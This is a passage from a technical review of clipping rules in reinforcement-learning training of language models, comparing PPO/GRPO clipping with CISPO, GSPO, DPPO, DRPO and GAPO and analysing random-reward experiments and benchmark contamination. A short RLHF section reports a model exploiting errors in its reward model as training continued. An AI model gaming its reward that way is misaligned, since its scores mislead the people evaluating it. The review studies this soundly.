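A third possible explanation is that training on random rewards makes a model better at recalling benchmark answers it had already memorized. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports a test in which models were given the first 60 percent of each MATH500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6 percent of the problems, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B, so many of them were probably in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data.

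Wu and colleagues, whose study produced these numbers, also used a program to generate new arithmetic problems. According to Mao and colleagues, correct rewards produced lasting gains on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. Yan and colleagues located parts of the network that appear to retrieve memorised answers. They found smaller gains on a newer benchmark and tentatively attributed those to answer formatting or unused ability.

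The small gains on AIME 2025 also suggest recall of specific answers, but other observations suggest that recall is not the full explanation. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they retold a problem with a different story. The model may have learnt how to handle certain types of problem along with some of the answers.

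Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot explain the gains, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. Neither result rules this explanation out. Qwen's lack of improvement shows that contamination is not sufficient for a gain, but it may still be necessary. They also report that both the base model and the teacher of R1-Distill-Llama-8B show contamination on MATH500, so its improvement could come from memorisation.

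Contamination and clipping could also both explain part of the improvement. Contamination could determine which behaviour is worth strengthening, and the training algorithm could then strengthen it. If the model usually starts to write a memorised solution, anything that concentrates the policy could make it reach the correct answer more often.

### Identical responses, different models

In September 2026, Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model from the effect of the responses it trains on. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with published intermediate versions. The earlier one comes from the end of pretraining, and the later one was trained on another 5 billion tokens that include more mathematics and other task-focused material.

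Each checkpoint produced a fixed set of responses to generated arithmetic problems, and Mao and colleagues assigned random rewards to the responses. They then trained both checkpoints on both sets, using the same rewards for each checkpoint. Each row of the table gives the results of 16 runs after 500 updates.

| Responses from | Learner | Initial accuracy | Mean gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
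| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set. Reward misalignment cannot explain this, because the number of correct answers that went unrewarded was the same for both checkpoints. Mao and colleagues conclude that the starting model matters beyond the quality of its responses. They do not think this refutes Chen and colleagues, who analysed models that train on their own responses.

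When the later checkpoint trained on the earlier one's responses, almost the entire mean gain came from a single run that reached 80 percent accuracy. Without that run, the mean gain would be 0.4 points. Of the 16 runs, 9 ended below the initial accuracy and 6 ended above it. The gains were more consistent when the later checkpoint trained on its own responses, with 13 of 16 runs improving and a median gain of 5.5 points.

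#### Was the clip active?

The published clipping statistics cover 923 of the paper's other runs but not these 64. As with any old data, clipping could have occurred if the trainer kept the probabilities from the checkpoint that wrote the responses, but not if it recomputed them with the learner before every update. If it kept the old probabilities, the two learners would have different ratios for the same response, so clipping could affect them differently even on identical data.

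The earlier set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues, in which the clip never acted, provides clearer evidence. Thirty of these runs used random rewards throughout, with four or eight responses per question.

| Checkpoint | Gains above 10 points, four responses | Mean gain | Gains above 10 points, eight responses | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 1 of 5 | +7.5 | 0 of 5 | +0.8 |
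| 5 billion tokens later | 2 of 5 | +8.9 | 0 of 5 | −4.0 |
| 50 billion tokens later | 2 of 5 | +13.8 | 0 of 5 | −6.1 |

One run without clipping rose from 16.0 to 85.5 percent, so a model can improve greatly on random rewards without it. The difference between four and eight responses may be due to chance, because in a larger exploratory sweep of 1,224 runs the rate of gains was almost the same for both.

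These gains are also hard to attribute to memorised answers, because a program generated new problems for the experiment. However, the later checkpoints had trained on similar arithmetic problems, so their training had already covered the methods.

#### How noise can raise accuracy

Random updates can raise a model's average accuracy even without a biased gradient. Suppose a model solves a problem with a probability of 20 percent, and random updates are equally likely to raise or lower the logit of success by 1. Its success rate becomes either 40.5 or 8.4 percent, which averages to 24.4 percent even though the average logit has not changed.

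Mao and colleagues give the general formula. If $\hat g$ is a random gradient with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, a step of size $\eta$ changes a smooth measure of behaviour $f$ by about

$$\mathbb E\big[f(\theta+\eta\hat g)-f(\theta)\big]\approx\frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla^2 f(\theta)\,\Sigma\big)$$

Whether noise helps or hurts depends on the curvature of $f$. In the example, noise helps when the success rate is below 50 percent and hurts when it is above. Chen and colleagues report the opposite for strong models, so noise in a single logit cannot explain all the results.

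The updates in these runs also had a systematic part, because Mao and colleagues added a small reference term to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.01. Its gradient lowers the probability of every sampled token, whatever the reward. With ordinary sampling, this effect can cancel on average. But the trainer sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability, so the term probably moved some probability towards less likely tokens. That shift would be away from the model's usual outputs, so it is unlikely to explain the gains, but removing the clip did not remove every possible bias.

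#### What the prompt contributes

Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real arithmetic questions rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy was between 14.5 and 23 percent at every evaluation.

The instruction mainly made the model change more. Accuracy moved up or down by an average of 12.6 points with the instruction, compared with 1.1 points without it. The mean change with the instruction was a loss of 3.0 points. Training on responses that look like solutions apparently changes how the model solves problems, but random rewards do not reliably improve it.

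Prompts had a similar influence in work by Clay and colleagues, which Mao and colleagues summarise. Qwen2.5-Math improved with random rewards when trained on mathematics questions. When trained on a broad collection of user conversations, it barely improved on the MATH benchmark and got worse on another set of competition problems. A preference for likely tokens would exist in both cases, so the outcome must also depend on the training text.

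### Which findings conflict?

Sorting the results by whether the clip was active removes some of the apparent disagreement.

| Work | Clip inactive or absent | Clip active |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | some runs improved, others declined | accuracy and code use rose |
| Oertell and colleagues | RLOO and REBEL stayed flat | PPO and GRPO rose or fell |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved | some runs improved, others declined |
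| Mao and colleagues | 5 of 30 runs gained over 10 points | not tested separately |

The first column shows that a model can improve on random rewards without clipping. Clipping may still raise the average gain or the chance of a gain. Only the first three works provide evidence on this, and they disagree about the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

The disagreement between Shao and colleagues and Chen and colleagues is the most important, because they used similar settings. One known difference is that Shao and colleagues used Qwen's official system prompt, while Chen and colleagues used their training software's default prompt, which asks for the final answer in a box. Shao and colleagues found that the untrained model's accuracy depends heavily on the prompt, and that even irrelevant placeholder text can raise it. A prompt that changes how often the model uses code before training would also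 change how much it could gain from using more code.

RLOO's flat results are harder to reconcile with the variable runs of Shao and colleagues. With one update per batch, GRPO's clip is inactive, and GRPO differs from RLOO mainly in how it scales the advantages. If GRPO's results vary and RLOO's do not, the reason is probably the size of the steps, the number of responses per update or the seeds.

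The OLMo-2 experiments are weaker evidence about the original gain because their updates are much noisier. Mao and colleagues updated the model after every four responses, while Chen and colleagues collected 2,048 responses per batch. If the responses are otherwise similar, the smaller batch makes the noise in each gradient estimate about 23 times as large. Mao and colleagues also used a learning rate 60 times as high, but the two rates are not directly comparable because Mao and colleagues trained only small added matrices.

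Noisy updates can also destroy a gain. In two runs that began with 50 steps of correct rewards, OLMo-2 reached 78.5 and 90.5 percent by step 100, then fell to 1.0 and 3.0 percent under random rewards. By contrast, Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its higher accuracy. Clipping may have helped preserve that gain, but the difference in batch size could also explain it.

The number of runs may matter more than any of these settings. In their first study, Mao and colleagues ran random-reward training five times on the checkpoint with 50 billion additional tokens, using four responses per question, and accuracy rose by an average of 13.8 points. When they later ran almost the same training with 32 seeds, accuracy fell in 25 of the runs, and the average change was a loss of 6.6 points. If results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B vary even half as much, two laboratories that each compare a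 handful of clipped and unclipped runs could easily get opposite answers.

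## What happens when the clip is replaced by something else?

Researchers can isolate the clip's effect by training on random rewards, which leave the model nothing to learn, but they can also keep real rewards and replace the clip with a different rule. The standard clip removes a token's gradient instead of reducing it, applies to each token separately, measures the change in a token's probability as a ratio, and uses the same thresholds for every prompt. Each of these properties is different in at least one published alternative. Nearly all the comparisons come from researchers who were proposing one of the rules, and some of the comparisons also changed other parts of the training.

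### Keeping every token's gradient

The Chinese AI company MiniMax (2025) introduced a rule called CISPO in *MiniMax-M1*, its report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model. In early experiments with the model's unusual architecture, GRPO failed to produce long chains of reasoning, and MiniMax traced the problem mainly to the clip. Words that signal reconsideration, such as "However", "Recheck", "Wait" and "Aha", were rare, and the model initially gave them low probabilities. Their ratios tended to be high after the first update on a batch, so the clip removed their gradients from later updates when the advantage was positive. Wrong answers that contained these words could still lower their probabilities, as in the earlier example of a shared opening word. MiniMax made 16 rounds of updates per batch and found that clip-higher helped less in this setting.

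CISPO keeps the gradient of every token and caps only its weight. With $c$ for the cap, each token contributes

$$\operatorname{sg}\big(\min(r,c)\big)\,\hat A\,\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

to the objective, where sg means that the optimiser treats the weight as a constant. The table shows the factor that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, using $\epsilon=0.2$ for the ordinary clip and a cap of 3 for CISPO.

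| Advantage | Ratio | PPO and GRPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 0 | +1.5 |
| +1 | 5 | 0 | +3 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| −1 | 5 | −5 | −3 |

CISPO caps the importance weight without removing any token's gradient, and MiniMax acknowledges that the method abandons the trust region. The cap also limits the very large corrections to tokens with negative advantages, whereas dual-clip removes those corrections entirely.

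MiniMax compared the algorithms by training Qwen2.5-32B on DAPO's mathematics data. On AIME 2024, CISPO scored higher than GRPO and DAPO after the same number of steps, and it matched DAPO's accuracy in half the steps. The comparison with DAPO is more informative because CISPO also uses DAPO's equal weighting of tokens, selection of questions and length penalty, which leaves the clip as the main difference. Those shared changes may account for part of CISPO's lead over GRPO. Both results come from one model and one small test.

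#### Which gradients need removing?

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that CISPO can be unstable. Qi, Zhou and colleagues trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least some of the time, so a stable algorithm should approach 100 percent accuracy on them. They took four gradient steps on each batch of 64 questions, with eight responses per question. Training collapsed without a clip or a cap, and it collapsed sooner with CISPO's cap, which was set to 3.

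They then added the smallest restriction that prevented the collapse, which was to remove the gradient of a token with a negative advantage once its probability had fallen by at least 0.5. A limit of 0.8 was too loose. At most 0.5 percent of updates pushed a token past the 0.5 limit.

When a probability falls by 0.5, the ratio is at most 0.5, because the old probability cannot exceed 1. The ordinary lower threshold of 0.8 would therefore have removed all these gradients too. In this test, stability depended on an extreme form of clip-low and did not require clip-high. This is consistent with MiniMax's observation, which concerns gradients that only clip-high removes. The useful and harmful effects of clipping may come largely from different thresholds.

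MiniMax nevertheless completed a three-week training run with CISPO. One possible reason is that MiniMax found and corrected a mismatch in numerical precision between its sampling and training software, whereas Qi and colleagues deliberately used a low-precision number format to expose instability. CISPO may work well only when such mismatches are small.

### Clipping whole responses

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage but decides token by token which gradients to remove. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, argue that the unit of clipping should match the unit of reward. Their method, GSPO, which they developed for Alibaba's Qwen models, computes a single ratio for a response $y$ of $T$ tokens:

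$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $s$ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO puts $s$ into the usual clipped objective. If a response has a positive advantage and $s$ is above the upper threshold, none of its tokens contribute to the gradient. Otherwise they all have the same weight.

GSPO's average over thousands of tokens moves very little, so its thresholds are much closer to 1 than GRPO's. Zheng and colleagues used 0.9997 and 1.0004 for GSPO, and 0.8 and 1.27 for GRPO. With an upper threshold of 1.0004, a response of 4,096 tokens can become about 5.1 times as likely before GSPO clips it. If every token's ratio rose to 1.001, GRPO would clip nothing and GSPO would clip the entire response.

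Averaging has two side effects. First, a single token can remove the gradient from every token in the response. If one token in that response becomes more than 5.1 times as likely and the rest do not change, all 4,096 tokens lose their gradients. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives a general derivation of this sensitivity to a few tokens. Second, changes in opposite directions cancel. If half the tokens have a ratio of 3/2 and the other half have a ratio of 2/3, $s$ is exactly 1 and GSPO clips nothing.

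Like the standard clip, GSPO sets no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative, so a response keeps its gradient however high its ratio rises. This matters less in GSPO because one token has little effect on the ratio of the whole response. A token ratio of 40 multiplies that token's gradient by 40 in GRPO, but in a 4,096-token response it raises the weight that GSPO applies to every token by only about 0.1 percent.

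#### More clipping, better training

Zheng and colleagues trained a model derived from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with four minibatches per batch. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, and changing the thresholds did not change the order of magnitude. GSPO still reached higher training rewards and better results on mathematics and programming benchmarks with the same amount of computation, so a high clip fraction does not by itself mean that training wastes useful data. Clip fractions are also hard to compare between GSPO and GRPO, because GSPO clips the ordinary tokens in a response along with the unusual ones.

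Zheng and colleagues take the result as evidence that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy. Much of that noise may come from their use of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through a few of its subnetworks, called experts. After a single update, about 10 percent of the experts selected for the same response were different. Such changes can make a token's probability, and therefore its ratio, jump for reasons that have little to do with learning.

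GRPO needed a workaround called Routing Replay to train properly on this model. Routing Replay forces the current policy to use the experts that the old policy selected. GSPO trained without it, which is a practical advantage. But Zheng and colleagues note that Routing Replay can limit the model's capacity, so some of GRPO's disadvantage may come from the workaround. The result may also not carry over to models that use all their parameters for every token.

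GSPO changes both the clipping and the weights. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) separates the two by training Qwen3-30B-A3B with GSPO's clipping but without its weights, and reports preliminary evidence that the clipping is what matters. This is expected given Zheng and colleagues' thresholds, because an unclipped positive response has a weight of at most 1.0004, and setting that weight to 1 hardly changes the gradient. However, the test does not rule out Zheng and colleagues' explanation, because both versions lack GRPO's unequal token weights.

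*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that a shared ratio hides differences between tokens and that GSPO's tight thresholds may restrict learning too much. The first objection matters less when the reward gives every token the same advantage than in tasks with several turns, where some steps may deserve more credit than others. For such tasks, Zheng and colleagues offer a variant of GSPO that keeps the shared ratio but allows each token to have a different advantage.

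### Ratio or probability moved?

CISPO and GSPO still use ratios to measure how much the policy has changed. Qi and colleagues argue that ratios are a poor measure for language models, whose vocabularies contain many very unlikely tokens. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is inside the usual clipping interval, yet 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3, which is far outside the interval, although only 0.002 of the probability has moved.

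The two measures agree on average. Total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves between tokens, equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1:

$$D_{\text{TV}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|r(a)-1|\,\big]$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, and their probabilities change from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.80 and 0.20. The total variation distance is 0.19. A sample of the first token gives an estimate of about 0.10, and a sample of the second gives 9.5. Averaging over many samples would give 0.19, but the clip uses only one sample for each token.

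Qi and colleagues' alternative, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps the direction rule of the ordinary clip and replaces the measure of distance. It removes a token's gradient if

$$\hat A\,(r-1)>0\quad\text{and}\quad D>\delta$$

The simplest version uses $D=|\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)|$, the change in the sampled token's probability. Another version groups all the other tokens into a single alternative and computes the KL divergence over the two outcomes. The table shows how far a token's probability can fall or rise before the token loses its gradient, using the values of $\delta$ from most of Qi and colleagues' large experiments.

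| Old probability | Ratio clip, ε = 0.2 | Probability moved, δ = 0.2 | KL version, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0012 | 0 to 0.201 | about 0 to 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.03 to 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 |

The last row weakens the argument from the fall to 0.80, because the probability rule with $\delta=0.2$ allows that fall too. This rule is never stricter than a ratio clip of 0.2, since an absolute change of 0.2 is always at least as large as 20% of a token's probability. It differs from the ratio clip by giving less likely tokens far more room to move in both directions. Only the KL version clearly tightens the limit for a token at 0.99.

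#### A matched comparison

Qi and colleagues ran five large experiments with Qwen3 models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. They gave GRPO with clip-higher, CISPO and DPPO the same cap of 5 on the weight, and computed every ratio from the same set of old probabilities. The methods therefore differed only in which gradients they removed, which makes these experiments better evidence about the clip than the comparisons by MiniMax and by Zheng and colleagues.

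DPPO reached higher training rewards and higher AIME scores than GRPO in all five. GRPO collapsed in one and CISPO in another. On the 30-billion-parameter MoE base model, DPPO also did better without a routing workaround than the other methods did with one. GSPO and DPPO may tolerate changes in routing because a jump in one rare token's ratio has little effect on the quantity each measures.

The probability version of DPPO used $\delta=0.2$ in four of the five experiments, while GRPO's thresholds were 0.8 and 1.27. DPPO was therefore looser for nearly all tokens, with a negligible exception for increases in tokens whose probability was between about 0.74 and 0.80. Its advantage in those four experiments cannot come from restraining large shifts in likely tokens, which is half of the argument for DPPO. If the gain is real, it must come from letting less likely tokens change more.

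A smaller experiment supports this. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO and clip-higher, and switched off the clip for tokens whose old probability was below 0.1. Training rewards rose considerably faster. They then switched off one threshold at a time for the same tokens:

- Without clip-high, entropy stayed high, but training was not much faster.
- Without clip-low, training was much faster at first, but entropy later collapsed and the reward fell.
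- Without either, training was both fast and stable.

The entropy changes match the signs that Park and colleagues found. The experiment also challenges DAPO's emphasis on the upper threshold, since most of the extra speed came from letting the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall. But a faster fall seems to need a faster rise to balance it. Clip-higher has the opposite imbalance because it loosens only the upper threshold. This may explain why GRPO with clip-higher ended with very high entropy in all five large experiments, while DPPO did not.

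#### Which words does the clip remove?

Qi and colleagues listed the 50 tokens that the ordinary clip affected most often at step 50 of a GRPO run with Qwen3-4B-Base. "Wait" and "Since" appear both among tokens with positive advantages and among those with negative ones. This supports MiniMax's observation that the clip removes gradients from words that begin a reconsideration. When such words have negative advantages, removing the gradient also protects them from further suppression.

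Qi and colleagues conclude that the clipped tokens are often critical to reasoning. The lists are weak evidence for this because they rank tokens by count, and both contain "the", "in" and "to", which are frequent in any text. To show that the clip affects reasoning words disproportionately, one would need to measure the share of each word's occurrences that it affects.

#### Is it a trust region?

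Qi and colleagues describe DPPO as better grounded in trust-region theory. They derive new bounds for responses of at most $T$ tokens without a discount factor, where TRPO's constant becomes infinite. If $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, the difference between true and surrogate improvement is at most

$$2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2$$

where $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ is the distance in the worst state. This is finite, but for 1,000 tokens, a maximum reward of 1 and a distance of only 0.01, it is about 200. An alternative bound, four times the expected sum of the distances over the response, equals 4 when the average distance per token is 0.001. Since a reward between 0 and 1 cannot improve by more than 1, neither bound guarantees anything at these distances, let alone at 0.2. The theory supports measuring total variation but not the thresholds that worked.

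DPPO's simple version also ignores changes among unsampled tokens. In the earlier three-token example, where only the unsampled tokens' probabilities changed, the true distance is 0.349, but the simple version measures zero. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens would detect the change. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, it performed about as well as the simple version, so such changes were either uncommon or not very harmful.

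#### Faster learning from a flawed reward

Qi and colleagues also compared DPPO and GRPO on RLHF. After 150 steps with the same reward model, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached a learned reward of 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automated judge compares a model's responses with those of a baseline, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 59.4 percent before training to 77.1 percent with GRPO and 80.9 percent with DPPO.

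By step 450, the learned rewards were 70.3 and 45.2, but Qi and colleagues found that later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, a sign that the model was exploiting errors in the reward model. A looser rule can therefore speed up over-optimisation as well as useful learning, and anyone who compares methods only by training reward would miss this.

### A pull back instead of a cut-off

DPPO, like the ordinary clip, leaves a token without a gradient once it has moved too far. Yao and colleagues propose a penalty that pulls it back. Their method, Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO), gives each token the value

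$$r\hat A-\frac{|\hat A|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,(r-1)^2$$

If the advantage favours the direction in which the token's probability has moved, this replacement multiplies the token's unclipped gradient by $1-|\pi_\theta-\pi_{\text{old}}|/\delta$. For the token with an old probability of 0.30, an advantage of +1 and $\delta=0.2$, the coefficient of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which includes the probability ratio, is 0.84 at a probability of 0.36, where the ordinary clip would act. The coefficient falls to zero at 0.50 and is −1 at 0.60, so beyond 0.50 the token's own term pushes its probability back down.

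Including $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in the penalty prevents overly large penalties on rare tokens. An older method, Simple Policy Optimization, leaves it out and so penalises the ratio. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that rose from 0.001 to 0.003 would get a factor of −27 under that method, even though it had a positive advantage and its probability rose by only 0.002. Under DRPO, the factor is about +3.

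Yao and colleagues report that DRPO made training more stable and efficient across several model sizes, architectures and precision settings. In their ablations, standard KL and total variation penalties could do worse, because their gradients again depend on the ratio. Adding a penalty for moving away from the old policy is therefore not enough unless the penalty has a suitable form.

DRPO does not solve the problem of very large updates when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high. Its penalty strengthens the correction when a token's probability has moved against its advantage. If the probability of a token with an advantage of −1 has risen from 0.001 to 0.04, the ordinary clip leaves a factor of −40 on the gradient of the token's log-probability, and DRPO's formula gives −48. Yao and colleagues describe the gradient weights as bounded, but the bound applies only to the multiplier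 on the ratio, and the ratio itself can still be very large.

#### A KL rule that remains a ratio clip

A rule that measures divergence need not differ much from the ordinary clip. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO*, replace the ratio test with an estimate of KL divergence from the sampled token:

$$r-1-\log r\le\delta$$

Wu and colleagues prove that clipping based on a KL estimate is equivalent to clipping the ratio with an upper threshold farther from 1 than the lower one. For example, if the lower threshold is 0.8, the upper one is 1.23. They report better stability and accuracy than with existing rules, and argue that the KL estimate gives clip-higher a more principled basis.

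Their condition uses only the ratio, so the same two thresholds apply to every token, whatever its probability. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 still passes, and one whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003 still fails. Any improvement over GRPO is therefore evidence for using unequal thresholds, not for measuring how much the whole distribution has changed.

The table of rules in Wu and colleagues' paper includes one called DCPO that lies between the two approaches. Its upper threshold is

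$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+4\epsilon_{\text{high}}/\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

With $\epsilon_{\text{high}}=0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 can become up to 5 times as likely, and one with probability 0.001 up to about 15 times. The probability rule with $\delta=0.2$ would allow increases to 21 and 201 times the original probability.

### Thresholds that depend on the prompt

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* keeps the ratio but changes the upper threshold according to how many responses in the group are correct. The paper's reason is that correct responses get larger advantages when they are rarer. Without division by the standard deviation, a correct response in a group of $k$ with $c$ correct answers has an advantage of $(k-c)/k$. In a group of eight, this is 0.875 if one response is correct and 0.125 if seven are. The probabilities of rare correct responses therefore rise faster,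 so a uniform threshold stops their updates early, although these responses carry the most information about hard problems.

The method, GAPO, sets

$$\epsilon_{\text{high}}(c)=\epsilon_{\text{low}}+\big(\epsilon_{\text{high}}^{\max}-\epsilon_{\text{low}}\big)\frac{k-c}{k-1}$$

When GAPO's token-level thresholds range from 0.2 to 0.28, a lone correct answer gets a threshold of 0.28, and each of seven correct answers gets about 0.21. The paper derives the idea from a KL trust region, in which the best ratio for a response grows exponentially with its advantage. For small changes, the theory would let the lone answer's ratio move seven times as far as that of each of the seven. GAPO keeps the theory's ordering, but its practical rule lets the lone answer's ratio move only about 1.3 times as far.

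DRPO and GAPO differ on whether the limit on how far a token can move should depend on its advantage. In DRPO, Yao and colleagues multiply the penalty by the size of the advantage so that the reward scale does not affect this limit. Without that factor, a token with an advantage of 1.73 could move three times as far as one with an advantage of −0.58 before the penalty balanced the reward. In GAPO's theory, this kind of dependence is desirable for positive advantages.

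The experiments are fairly well controlled. In the main ones, GAPO uses GSPO's response-level ratio and changes only the upper threshold, and the baselines include a narrow and a wide uniform clip. The researchers also resumed training with GAPO from a checkpoint at step 600, when the wide uniform clip had begun to take effect often. Pass@k stayed higher than with the uniform clip, so earlier differences between the runs cannot explain this result.

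For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the table gives accuracy on AIME 2024. F-GSPO keeps the uniform clip but reduces the advantages of responses to easier problems.

| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5 | 60.0 |
| GSPO | 41.3 | 73.3 |
| F-GSPO | 40.2 | 73.3 |
| GAPO | 44.0 | 76.7 |

GSPO training accounts for 12.8 of the 15.5 points gained in pass@1, and the adaptive threshold adds the other 2.7. The difference in pass@16 is one problem out of 30. When training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GAPO kept about 11 AIME problems above a 5 percent solve rate, compared with roughly 7 to 9 for the uniform thresholds. This suggests adaptive thresholds mainly help a model keep rare solutions, though the effect is modest.

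### What open training recipes use

Published recipes have not settled on one replacement. In June 2026, Yao and colleagues still described PPO's ratio clipping as the dominant method. Alibaba used GSPO for its Qwen3 models, and MiniMax used CISPO for M1. *ACLArena* (September 2026), a study of agents that learn several tasks in succession, used GSPO at every stage because token weights can vary so much over long tasks. These examples show adoption, but they do not compare the rules.

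The name of an algorithm does not fully specify its clip. Wu and colleagues note that a widely used training framework applies dual-clip by default, so a run labelled GRPO may already limit very high ratios for negative advantages. The usual GRPO baseline has also changed. Zheng and colleagues set its upper threshold to 1.27, as did Qi and colleagues in their large experiments, so these newer rules were compared with a form of clip-higher rather than with the original threshold of 1.2.

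Recipes also differ in which old probabilities they use. Some use the ones recorded during sampling, but many open-source implementations recompute them with the training software before the first update. Qi and colleagues found that recomputing could undo the benefit of a good rule. When they switched a stable DPPO run to recomputed probabilities, the mismatch between the sampling and training software grew and training collapsed. Using the recorded probabilities also avoids an extra pass through the model, which they estimate saves about 25 percent of the training compute. Zheng and colleagues usually recompute, but they expect GSPO to work with the recorded values because it averages small numerical errors over the whole response.

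## How can the side effects be tested?

Most of the proposed replacements change more than one property of the clip, so it is hard to tell which change made the difference. A cleaner test turns clip-high and clip-low on and off separately and changes nothing else. Full training runs take a lot of compute and their results vary a lot by chance, so it makes sense to start with a simulation that needs almost no compute, then compare single updates of a real model, and do full runs last.

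### A three-token simulation

The smallest useful test has one state and three tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Each round samples 16 groups of eight tokens, sets each reward by a coin flip and makes one update per group, so it never uses a sample twice.

```
repeat for many rounds:
    z_old = log([0.90, 0.05, 0.05]);  p_old = softmax(z_old)
    sample 16 groups of 8 tokens from p_old
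    flip a fair coin for each token's reward (0 or 1)
    A = (reward - group mean) / group std     # 0 if all rewards are equal

    for (low, high) in [(off,off), (on,off), (off,on), (on,on)]:
        z = z_old
        for each group:
            p = softmax(z);  r = p / p_old;  g = 0
            for each sampled token a with advantage A:
                if high and A > 0 and r[a] > 1.2: skip this token
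                if low  and A < 0 and r[a] < 0.8: skip this token
                g += r[a] * A * (onehot(a) - p) / 8
            z += eta * g
        record entropy(softmax(z)) - entropy(p_old)
```

All four settings use the same tokens and rewards, so they give identical results until a ratio first crosses an active threshold.

The formulas for entropy change give a rough idea of what to expect. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.2$, each unlikely token has about a 6 percent chance of being above the upper threshold at the last update and a 3 percent chance of being below the lower one. The sizes in the table are hand estimates for checking the code, not simulation results. They don't account for clipping itself pulling ratios back.

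| Clip-low | Clip-high | Entropy compared with no clip | Estimated change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | | +0.0011 |
| on | off | higher | +0.0014 |
| off | on | lower | −0.0003 |
| on | on | lower | about 0 |

Entropy rises without a clip because of the second-order effect that Chen and colleagues described for policies with one dominant token. With both clips on, the estimated changes almost cancel, so the clip can appear to do nothing when it has in fact offset a rise. The test should therefore compare the change in entropy with that in the unclipped setting, not just check whether entropy rose or fell. At $\eta=0.5$, many more ratios cross the thresholds, and entropy should fall by roughly 0.01 per round with both clips.

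Using the same samples in all four settings also saves a lot of computation. The entropy change in a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.033, more than 20 times the effect of clip-high. With separate samples for each setting, the clip-high effect would need about 10,000 rounds per setting to reach three standard errors, and the clip-low effect would need about 180,000.

Starting from equal probabilities gives a stronger test of the theory that clipping's effect on entropy depends on the shape of the policy. A token that rises from 0.33 to 0.40 becomes the most likely one, so removing updates that would raise it further keeps the distribution flatter. Clip-high and clip-low should now both raise entropy. If clip-high still lowered it, either the code or the theory would be wrong.

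A second pass over the same 128 samples would show how much the predictions depend on using each response only once.

### One update from a cloned state

The simulation has no shared parameters and no momentum. The cloned-state experiment in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* includes both, so repeating it is the natural next step. Park and colleagues took checkpoints at steps 120, 240 and 360 from only three training configurations (the usual clip, no clip-high and no clip-low) and used two batches per checkpoint, which gave 18 combinations. Checkpoints from the same run may behave alike, so a repetition should use more runs and report the result for each run.

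The experiment should also branch later in the round, because few ratios have moved far from 1 after the first update. Copying the training state again after 8 and 15 updates would show how the effect grows.

#### Sorting the removed gradient

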